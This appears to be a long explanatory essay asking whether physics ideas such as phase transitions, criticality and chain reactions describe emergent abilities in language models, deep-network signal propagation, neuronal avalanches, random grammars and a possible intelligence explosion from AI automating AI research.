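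A physicist would expect results to form two clusters near a first-order transition, where two phases can coexist, as liquid and vapor do when water boils.

They are also what we would expect from any process that has to get past an obstacle. A radioactive atom has either decayed or not, so a collection of identical atoms falls into two groups without any phase transition. Suppose that at each step of training, a network has a small constant chance $r$ of finding the attention pattern it needs. After $t$ steps, the share of seeds that have succeeded is

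$$1 - e^{-rt}$$

Most of the time, the networks will form two clusters, those that have found the pattern and those that haven't. If larger networks search faster, the share that have found it by the end of training will rise gradually with size, as Zhao and colleagues observed. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger networks may search faster because each attention head looks for patterns independently, so a network with more heads has more chances. In their artificial tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss, which supports this explanation.

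A search does not explain every case. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure, which is correct for English, and one based on word order. Test sentences showed which rule a network had learned. Networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent. With six layers, most scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had settled on the wrong rule. Those networks had already found a rule that fitted their training examples, so a continuing search can't explain their failure. They are more like a magnet below its critical temperature, which can settle pointing up or down.

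Both explanations can also be true. Freezing is a phase transition, but ice has to overcome an energy barrier to form, which is why very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. So the clusters show only that there are two kinds of outcome, with few networks in between. To learn whether these are phases, researchers would need to find out what keeps them apart and how that changes with network size.

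### What is missing from the comparison with water

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) raises three objections to treating jumps in ability as phase transitions. First, it isn't clear that abilities have phases, especially if some jumps disappear when ability is measured differently. Second, the control parameter in physics is typically a single quantity such as temperature, while "scale" refers to a vast body of text, a vast number of interdependent weights, or both. Third, a jump in accuracy does not show that the network has reorganized internally.

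The experiments with many seeds weaken the first objection, because distinct outcomes appeared under smooth measures too. The second objection needs some care. Physicists often deal with several control parameters, such as temperature and pressure for water, and vary one while holding the others fixed. Developers of language models usually change size, data and computation together, and may improve data quality too. Wei and colleagues report 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while two older models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. If the threshold moves that much between families of models, the number of parameters alone is a poor control parameter.

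Baherwani and colleagues have since partly answered the third objection by identifying a specific internal change that causes a new ability. But a new pattern in a few attention heads is a local change, whereas freezing reorganizes all the water. Krakauer and colleagues also set a higher standard for emergence, requiring a new, simpler description of the system that predicts its behavior without the small-scale details. For example, engineers can use a fluid's pressure and density to predict how it flows without following any molecules. A benchmark score doesn't provide such a description. Krakauer and colleagues complain that most of the literature on language models has lost this idea, including the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), most of which equate emergence with a sudden appearance.

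They find some cases more persuasive. In one, described by Guth and Ménard, an image-recognition network's error on new data rises to a peak and then falls as the network grows. At the peak, the statistics of its weights change from one mathematical form to another, which suggests the network has started to represent its inputs in a new way. In another, a language model's loss drops as the model acquires an internal structure for syntax.

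The objections rest on a distinction between two sources of order. In what Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" systems, complex structure comes from many simple, nearly identical parts. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected this property. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, brains and economies, absorb their structure from a complex environment. Language models are clearly "knowledge-in" systems, because training adjusts every weight individually to fit text that people wrote. Their abilities can therefore improve abruptly without any collective effect. Nobody would call it a phase transition when a computer program that did nothing useful works perfectly after a programmer adds the last missing loop.

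This is a good reason not to infer a phase transition from abruptness alone, but it doesn't rule one out. Krakauer and colleagues agree that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, and their examples include the kind of memory found in Hopfield's network. The designer sets every connection in that network to fit patterns supplied from outside, yet the network has a phase transition. Its many neurons all follow the same simple rule, and the theory describes their collective state with a single number, the overlap with a stored pattern. Nobody has found a comparably simple description of how a large language model learns to add.

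### When size is the control parameter

Physicists can vary a magnet's temperature and size separately, so they can check whether magnetization changes more steeply with temperature in larger magnets. When a language model's ability is plotted against its number of parameters, size takes the place of temperature. This leaves only one curve, so researchers can't check whether it gets steeper in larger systems.

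In the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve toward larger models but leaves its shape exactly the same on the usual logarithmic axis. With the exponent for three-digit addition, an answer ten times as long would need about twelve times as many parameters for the same accuracy. Answer length is therefore not a substitute for the size of a physical system, although $p^L$ gets steeper as $L$ grows. The tokens in this model also don't influence one another, unlike the spins in a magnet.

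Researchers can get around the problem by varying something else, such as the amount of training or the share of relevant data, and repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes. The share of seeds that succeed would then distinguish between the explanations. If there are two phases whose free energies grow in proportion to the size $N$ of the network, the odds of finding a network in one phase rather than the other are roughly

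$$e^{kN(x - x_c)}$$

where $x$ is the control parameter, $x_c$ is the transition point and $k$ is a constant. The share of successes rises from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about $4.4/(kN)$, so doubling the size of the network halves the range in which seeds disagree.

A random search predicts something different. With a constant chance of success at each step, it takes about 22 times as many steps for 90 percent of seeds to succeed as for 10 percent. If larger networks simply search faster, both times get shorter, but the ratio stays at 22. (Needing several patterns one after another would lower the ratio, but it would still not depend on size.)

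The existing data do not settle the question. Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The three curves overlap, so the bend at a loss of 2.2 shows no sign of getting sharper as models grow. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of exam questions for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed a much smaller share than the one with 0.5 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model also made five passes through the data while the smaller made two. The Pythia models come closest to what is needed, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Baherwani and colleagues use them to show that the average time to learn a task falls with size. It would be more informative to know whether the spread in those times, relative to the average, also falls.

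A convincing case would therefore need to measure an internal mechanism, such as the attention patterns behind an ability. It would also need to show that the range of disagreement between training runs with different random seeds shrinks in larger networks, as a theory had predicted beforehand.

### How well can anyone predict a jump?

Forecasters don't need a theory of phases if they can predict large models' abilities by extrapolating from small ones. Ganguli and colleagues question whether they can, because harmful abilities could appear as abruptly as the ability to do addition did, and developers might not know to look for them.

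Some jumps are more predictable than they look. GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 8 and 80 percent on three-digit addition. If careful testing had put the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter model between 0.1 and 0.9 percent, the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted between 73 and 92 percent for the largest model from the two smaller ones. A plot of plain accuracy for the two smaller models would not have suggested such a large increase. But this prediction is made in hindsight, for a task that suits the formula. It also requires a large test, because a model with 0.1 percent accuracy gets only about one question in a thousand right.

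When a model shows no sign of an ability, researchers can try to bring it out. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear in smaller models after additional training on the task itself. This suggests that the smaller models had enough capacity but had seen too few relevant examples. Loss can also help researchers anticipate abilities. Within one family of models, Du and colleagues could estimate a model's scores from its loss, which developers can predict well. But they could identify the threshold at a loss of 2.2 only after some models had crossed it, and they warn that larger models may or may not have further thresholds.

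A harder problem, according to *Emergent abilities and grokking*, is that for many tasks nobody knows the parts of a complex ability until a model has solved the task, so nobody can forecast the ability from its parts. Even if we could predict exactly the loss of a model trained with ten times the computation, we would not know which new tasks it could do.

If success also depends on the seed, a forecast for a particular model can only be a probability. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting how likely a run is to acquire the ability separately from how well it will perform if it does. Researchers can estimate both for small networks by training hundreds of them. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so its engineers cannot tell whether another seed would have given a different outcome.

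## Do learning systems work best near a critical point?

A magnet is unusually sensitive at its critical point. Patches of aligned spins occur at every size, so a small disturbance can have effects at any distance. Some researchers therefore expect systems that process information to work best at such a point, between a state too rigid to respond and one too disorderly to retain information. The idea did badly in an early test on simple computer models, but a much narrower version later did well in deep neural networks.

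### The edge of chaos

The early test used cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and at every step a table determines its new value from its current value and those of its neighbors. Some tables make the row freeze after a few steps, others make it repeat a pattern, and others produce what looks like noise.

In 1990 Christopher Langton studied how this behavior varies with a number he called λ. For cells with two values, λ is the share of entries in the table that are 1. He sampled many random tables for two-dimensional automata and found that as λ rises from zero, the typical behavior goes from frozen to periodic, then to complicated, long-lasting patterns, and finally to chaos. He compared this change to melting. Computation requires storing and moving information, and Langton thought both were most likely near the transition, where patterns last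 longest. People came to call this idea "computation at the edge of chaos."

Norman Packard had already tested a version of it in 1988. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly discards the worst candidates and replaces them with mutated combinations of the others. The candidates were tables, and their task was to turn every cell in a row to 1 if the row started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 otherwise. Each cell responds only to itself and three neighbors on either side, so information has to travel along the row. After 100 generations, Packard's tables clustered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the transitions to chaos, which he had located at about 0.25 and 0.80.

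Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), though they could not obtain all of Packard's settings. They evolved 100 tables for 100 generations in each of 30 runs, used rows of 149 cells, and scored every table on 300 starting rows. Their tables clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near Packard's values.

They also argued that good tables for this task should have λ close to one half. If someone swaps all the 0s and 1s in a row, the right answer swaps too. A table that mostly outputs 0s will sometimes remove 1s from a row in which they are the majority, and so risks getting the answer wrong. Other researchers had designed a table by hand with λ of exactly one half. It scored about 0.98, while the best evolved tables reached 0.95. According to Langton's averages, λ = 0.5 is deep in the chaotic region, but this table doesn't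 behave chaotically.

Chance also moves the tables toward equal numbers of ones and zeros. A table for this task has 128 entries, and about 16 million times as many tables have 64 ones as have 32. When Mitchell and colleagues picked the survivors at random instead of by score, the share of ones in the population still drifted to one half.

They never found out why Packard's results were different, though they suspected some unreported feature of his program. Packard's experiment was the only one that had measured computing ability separately from λ, so without it the hypothesis rested on intuition. Their study does not show that the edge of chaos is useless for computation. The problem is largely with λ as a control parameter, because tables with the same λ can behave very differently and the best λ depends on the task.

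### How far a signal travels

Researchers can calculate where the transition is in a deep neural network. The network passes its input through many layers, and the weights in each layer are random before training. For the network to learn, differences between inputs must survive to the last layer, and the gradient must get back to the first.

The calculation is simplest for ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose that each layer has $N$ units, and that each unit adds up its inputs using random weights with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. On average, replacing the negative sums with zero removes half of the signal's mean square. Its variance $q$ therefore changes from layer $l$ to the next according to

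$$q_{l+1} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q_l$$

At $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, the signal's variance stays the same at any depth. At 1.8, each layer preserves 90 percent of the variance, so about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 layers. At 2.2, 100 layers multiply it by about 14,000. The gradient shrinks or grows by the same factor as it passes back through the layers.

In 2016 Ben Poole and colleagues analyzed wide networks with other kinds of units, such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The signal can't explode in these networks, but it can still lose information. In the ordered phase, any two inputs look more and more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic phase, even two nearly identical inputs end up different. The boundary is where

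$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big] = 1$$

Here $\phi'(z)$ is the slope of the unit's response to its summed input $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random weights. For ReLU units, $\chi$ is the factor $\sigma_w^2/2$ from above.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a prediction about training. In the ordered phase, the gap between the correlation of two inputs and its final value shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $\xi$ layers, with

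$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}$$

This depth is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\chi = 0.99$, and it becomes infinite at the critical line. To test whether this depth limits training, they trained tanh networks with between 10 and 300 layers on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. Networks learned if they were no deeper than about $6\xi$, which would be 57 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 600 for $\chi = 0.99$. The limit did not noticeably depend on the images, the training algorithm or the length of training. At $6\xi$, the gap has shrunk to about 1/400 of its original size, but they could not explain why the limit is six times $\xi$.

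The theory also predicts that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical point. Dropout is a common training technique in which the program switches off a random selection of units for each input, so two identical inputs no longer stay identical. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off just 1 percent of the units limited networks to about 100 layers, and the recalculated $\xi$ still predicted which networks would learn. The distance a signal travels therefore matters even without a critical point, and being critical helps only because signals travel furthest there.

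This is a much better result than Langton's, because it comes from the network's own equations and gives a number that experiments can check. But it is about whether random networks, before any training, are able to learn at all. Networks closer to the critical line seemed to learn faster, but Schoenholz and colleagues did not try to show that they ended up more accurate. The result also does not imply that a trained network is critical.

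It is also somewhat unclear which line matters. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) distinguishes the edge of chaos, which concerns the correlation between inputs, from a line along which the network responds most strongly to its input. The two lines meet at a single point and separate once the units have random offsets. In this analysis, the second line marks where training starts to work.

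Later designs made the tuning less important. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the layer. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard mean and variance. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) shows that when a network uses both at full strength, $\xi$ is infinite for any starting weights. Such networks are in effect critical everywhere, so there is no special point to find.

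Transformers use both techniques, but attention can still make the representations of all the words in a text nearly identical, or it can concentrate on very few words. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how strong the residual connections must be, for a given number of layers, to prevent the first problem. Removing normalization also brings back the need for tuning. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) studied transformers that replace normalization with tanh-like functions. Their gradients grow much faster with depth than those of normalized transformers, which explains why they can be harder to train.

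### Avalanches in the brain

Neuroscientists can't write down a brain's equations and solve for its critical point, so they have had to look for signs of one. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that activity in cultured brain tissue comes in bursts, which they called neuronal avalanches. The sizes of the bursts followed a power law, with the probability of a burst of size $s$ roughly proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, so a burst ten times as large was about 32 times as rare. A model at its critical point would produce this pattern. If each active neuron activates fewer than one other on average, bursts soon die out, and if it activates more than one, they tend to spread through the whole network. If the average is exactly one, bursts of all sizes occur.

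Many other processes also produce power laws. In an example from the 1950s, a monkey types at random on a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar, hitting each key equally often. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and divides the probability of each one by 27. The frequency of a word therefore falls with its rank approximately as a power, with an exponent of $\ln 27/\ln 26 \approx 1.01$. This closely resembles Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies in real languages, although random typing is not near any transition.

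Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have repeatedly made this objection to the brain data. In *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (2010), they found that the apparent power law in one set of brain recordings depended on how large a signal had to be to count as an event. In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015), they simulated a standard network of neurons with settings far from any transition. The exponents were 1.42 for avalanche size and 2.11 for duration, close to the 1.5 and 2 expected at criticality. They then replaced the neurons with independent random units that shared only a varying firing rate, and got the same power laws.

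Supporters of the hypothesis accepted part of this. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen said that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise". He and others turned to a stricter test. If an avalanche's size has exponent $\tau$ and its duration has exponent $\alpha$, the theory of critical systems predicts that average size grows with duration as a power

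$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\tau - 1}$$

The simulated network of Touboul and Destexhe failed this test. Its exponents imply that $\gamma$ should be 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50.

This did not end the dispute, because the result depends on how researchers fit the exponents. Real recordings contain few very large avalanches, so researchers usually fit the curve only up to some cutoff. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied the procedure of a prominent 2019 study to their two noncritical models, and both passed with many choices of cutoff. The 2019 study had found every system it examined to be critical, from awake animals to slices of tissue, and had included no noncritical system for comparison.

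Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, replied that random units cannot explain everything in the data. They don't interact or process information, and their activity lacks the correlations over long periods found in living networks. He also cited experiments in which disturbed networks return toward the critical point. Disturbing a system usually gives better evidence than the shape of a curve, and nothing would make independent random units return. But Hengen's group, which has done some of this work, uses the exponent test to judge closeness to criticality, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent.

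The hypothesis remains popular and unproven. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain". Yet *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson's patients* cites studies in which sustained attention seems to move the brain away from criticality, which would be surprising if criticality were best for thinking. Carcamo and Lynn (2026) found in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* that models fitted to recordings from mouse brains end up close to critical points without fine-tuning, and more so as the number of neurons grows. A fitted model that looks critical is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the brain has tuned itself. In November 2026, Erdi and Ribeiro still described the hypothesis as "continuously debated" in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*. In one of the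 studies they introduce, researchers kept a network's activity fixed and changed only how they processed the measurements, which heavily distorted the exponents.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss also falls approximately as a power law in the model's size and the amounts of training data and computation. Since critical systems follow power laws too, someone might take this as a sign that language models are near a critical point.

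A system's error can follow a power law even when the system has no critical point. Suppose a program has to predict a quantity that varies smoothly across a space with $d$ dimensions. It divides the space into $N$ equal cells and stores one value for each. The width of a cell is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, and so is the typical error. Using ten times as many cells cuts the error by 90 percent in one dimension, but by only 21 percent in ten dimensions. The error follows a power law in both cases, although neither involves a critical point.

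In this example the exponent depends on the data, and measured exponents vary too. The exponent for model size is below 0.1 for a language model's overall loss, but about 0.93 for three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Physicists infer universality when exponents agree, as they nearly do for substances as different as fluids and magnets. A critical exponent can depend on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, so variation does not rule out a critical point, but current scaling laws are not evidence for one. They may still help predict the loss of larger models, since that requires only that the trend continue.

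### Random grammars

Some physicists have looked for critical behavior in text itself. DeGiuli (2018), in *Random Language Model*, studied artificial languages with random grammars. Some rules in these grammars replace one symbol with two others, as a sentence divides into a subject and a predicate, and other rules turn symbols into words. Each rule has a random weight that determines how often it applies. When the weights are nearly equal, the sentences look like noise. As the weights become more unequal, the sentences acquire structure, a change DeGiuli described as a phase transition.

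Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021) disagreed in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*. They showed that the proposed order parameter depends on the leading eigenvector of a matrix of probabilities that the grammar determines, and they found no transition in this analysis. They suggested that a transition might require a more complex grammar, in which the rule for a symbol can depend on its neighbors.

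*Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (Toji, Takahashi and colleagues, April 2026) reported a transition in a grammar of this type. Its "sentences" are rows of up to 4,096 symbols, usually of 20 kinds. At each step, the program either splits a symbol into two copies of itself or may change it to another kind. At low temperature, changes that make the symbol match its neighbors are more likely. Below a temperature of about 0.24, one kind of symbol tends to dominate, and this shift is sharper in longer sentences, as expected in a phase transition.

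The result is surprising because a line of spins that interact only with their neighbors has no such transition. Toji and colleagues think the difference arises because their sentences grow. Two symbols that are now far apart may have been neighbors when the sentence was short, and they can still be correlated as a result. This explanation is plausible, and anyone who reasoned only from the line of spins would have missed it.

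However, Toji and colleagues go too far in attributing the transition to "the intrinsic nature of language". The symbols in their model have no meanings, and the grammar treats every kind of symbol the same. They support the model by noting that it roughly reproduces Zipf's law, but random typing does too. They cite emergent abilities as a motivation, but they simulated a grammar and did not examine text from a trained network.

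Two months later, Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, returned to the original, simpler grammar. They let the number of hidden symbols $N$ grow to infinity while the temperature $\epsilon$, which is low when the weights are very unequal, falls to zero, in such a way that

$$x = \epsilon \ln N$$

stays fixed. In this limit they find several changes as $x$ decreases. At $x = 1$, the two symbols that a rule produces start to be correlated. At $x = 1/2$, some symbols become more common than others. At $x = 1/8$, a few rules come to dominate, and the unpredictability of the text drops sharply. The analysis at and below this last point relies on an approximation, which agrees well with simulations.

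Giorlandino and colleagues write that this settles the debate. The earlier result could still be right, though, because a finite grammar still changes smoothly and the limit is extremely remote. In some of their simulations $N$ is 40, and making $\ln N$ ten times as large would require about $10^{16}$ symbols. They argue that the limit is relevant to real languages because features such as case, tense and gender multiply the number of symbols. That is a reason to study the limit, but it doesn't show that any real language is close to it.

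They also compare their model with natural texts, in which the number of different words grows approximately as the square root of the text's length. The model gives a similar exponent near $x = 1/8$, so they suggest that natural languages are close to the transition. This is again an inference from a power law to a critical point, and it relies on rough agreement about one exponent.

A second comparison uses OLMo 2, an open language model whose prediction error falls as it receives more of the preceding text. The theory matches this curve well over a wide range. But the theoretical curve falls very slowly, and Giorlandino and colleagues chose two constants to fit it, so other slowly falling curves might fit about as well. They also assumed from the start that the text was in the ordered phase, so the fit cannot show that a transition separates text from noise.

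## Does AI that improves AI behave like a chain reaction?

A nuclear reactor also has a critical point, though a much simpler one than a magnet's. When a uranium nucleus splits, it usually releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, some disappear into other atoms, and some split further nuclei. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If $k$ is 0.9, a thousand fissions cause 900 more, which cause 810, and the reaction dies out. Counting the first, each fission leads to a total of

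$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

fissions, which is 10 for $k = 0.9$ and 1,000 for $k = 0.999$. If $k$ is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit until something lowers $k$, such as heat or a control rod.

The first reactor went critical in Chicago on 2 December 1942. According to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Enrico Fermi's team took $k$ to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes. At that value, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons in such a reactor cause a fission or disappear within about a thousandth of a second. The average was about a hundred times longer because some neutrons, fewer than 1 percent, emerge seconds later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. Without these delayed neutrons, the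 number of neutrons would have doubled about once a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the delay between generations as well as on $k$.

Fermi also knew roughly when to expect the reaction. The value of $k$ depends on how many neutrons a fission releases, how many are absorbed by other atoms and how many escape. His team had studied these quantities in smaller piles. As they stacked the large pile, they measured how strongly it multiplied neutrons and predicted which layer would make it critical.

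### From neutrons to ideas

In 1950 Alan Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile. He wrote that an idea presented to most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that in a few "super-critical" minds it can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task would design better machines than they can, and those machines would design better ones still. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) quotes his conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

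Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but no estimate of its strength. A pile with $k = 0.9$ also has a feedback loop, but one too weak to sustain a chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made the loop's strength the central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets from using its improved abilities on itself. He had no direct data, so he looked at other cases, such as the growth of human brains and of computing power.

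### From $k$ to $r$

Economists who study innovation have an equation for this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies it to AI software:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the software and $L$ is the research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many of them on the same hardware. $L$ then grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

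$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, it takes them one and a half months. If each doubling goes on requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the total time for all future doublings is

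$$2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.75} = 8 \text{ months}$$

If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

The reactor's series appears again here, but now it adds up periods of time. A finite sum means infinitely many doublings by a certain date, which of course can't happen in reality. The thresholds for $k$ and $r$ therefore mean different things:

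| | Chain reaction with constant $k$ | AI research with constant $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Dies out | Keeps growing, but ever more slowly |
| Exactly 1 | Stays steady | Grows exponentially |
| Above 1 | Grows exponentially | Grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite in finite time |

The reactor analogy could easily lead people to underestimate how much software can improve when $r$ is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

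### Estimates of $r$

Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ from past human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of publishing researchers. Its median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of program are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently programs learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for solving one type of logical puzzle.

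Different values within the range for image recognition would lead to very different futures. The next table assumes, as Eth and Davidson do, that ten researchers achieve in one month what one researcher achieves in ten months ($\lambda = 1$), and that the first doubling takes a month.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 7 doublings in the first year |
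| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | No limit, reached after 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 0.67 | No limit, reached after 3 months |

Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, about 1 to 4, because these estimates leave out improvements that let software do new things and some techniques applied after the main training. They based this adjustment mostly on judgment. The estimates also mainly concern how efficiently a system can be trained, while the argument depends on how efficiently it can be run.

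*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites later estimates by Whitfill of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With these values, $r$ is about 1.39 and each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. A $\lambda$ above 1 is surprising because it means doubling the effort more than doubles the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the more familiar case, in which $\lambda$ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

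The studies are also less independent than they look. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* adds the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software, but it notes that, like Eth and Davidson, it draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

### Computing power, experiments and data

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers use computing power to test ideas, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more computers. In a feedback loop that runs on software alone, the number of computers stays the same. If discoveries depend on ever larger experiments, the loop would differ critically from a reactor, where each fission supplies everything the next one needs except fuel.

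Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power. They found that it can do so easily in their baseline model but hardly at all in their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. Under the alternative model, more labor would achieve little without more computing power. Neither model fits the data closely enough to settle the question.

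Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, and that researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Eth and Davidson also note that the experiments worth running may get larger as the best models do. Data could also be a limit. A program can generate any number of mathematical exercises and check the answers, but results from a laboratory or a factory can arrive only as fast as the physical processes that produce them.

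Training a new model can take months. Like the late neutrons in Fermi's pile, this delay would slow the loop without stopping it. But if every doubling needed a training run of some minimum length, the doubling times could not keep shrinking, and growth could be at most exponential. Eth and Davidson expect better software to shorten training as well.

Finally, $r$ will not stay constant, because software on fixed hardware can only get so good, and $r$ must fall to zero near that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human level. They note that the most powerful AI systems of early 2025 took about a hundred times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that training could become far more efficient. But this gives no value for $r$ when AI takes over the research. A reactor's $k$ also changes as the fuel heats up or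 runs down, but physicists know why and can calculate by how much. The exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$ summarize past data, and nobody has derived them from anything more basic.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. To measure the share, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

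The 26 percent figure can't be read as a kind of $k$, because research tasks are not interchangeable the way neutrons are. In a pile that is not yet critical and has a steady outside source of neutrons, the share of neutrons that come from fission does equal $k$. But Claude could lead most research tasks while people do the few that all the others depend on. Even a figure of 100 percent would not show whether AI that improves AI behaves like a chain reaction, because the model already assumes full automation and $r$ can still be above or below 1.

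A second measurement is of research results. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

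This change has more than one possible cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and need not continue. Pretraining loss also misses part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Calculating $r$ from a fall in loss would also require knowing how much effort produced the fall and how much better the new models are at research.

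METR has come closer to observing the feedback loop itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many benchmarks, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

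Another possible explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic got the same one-time speedup as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and their pace then stayed roughly constant. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out, but the public curve does not.

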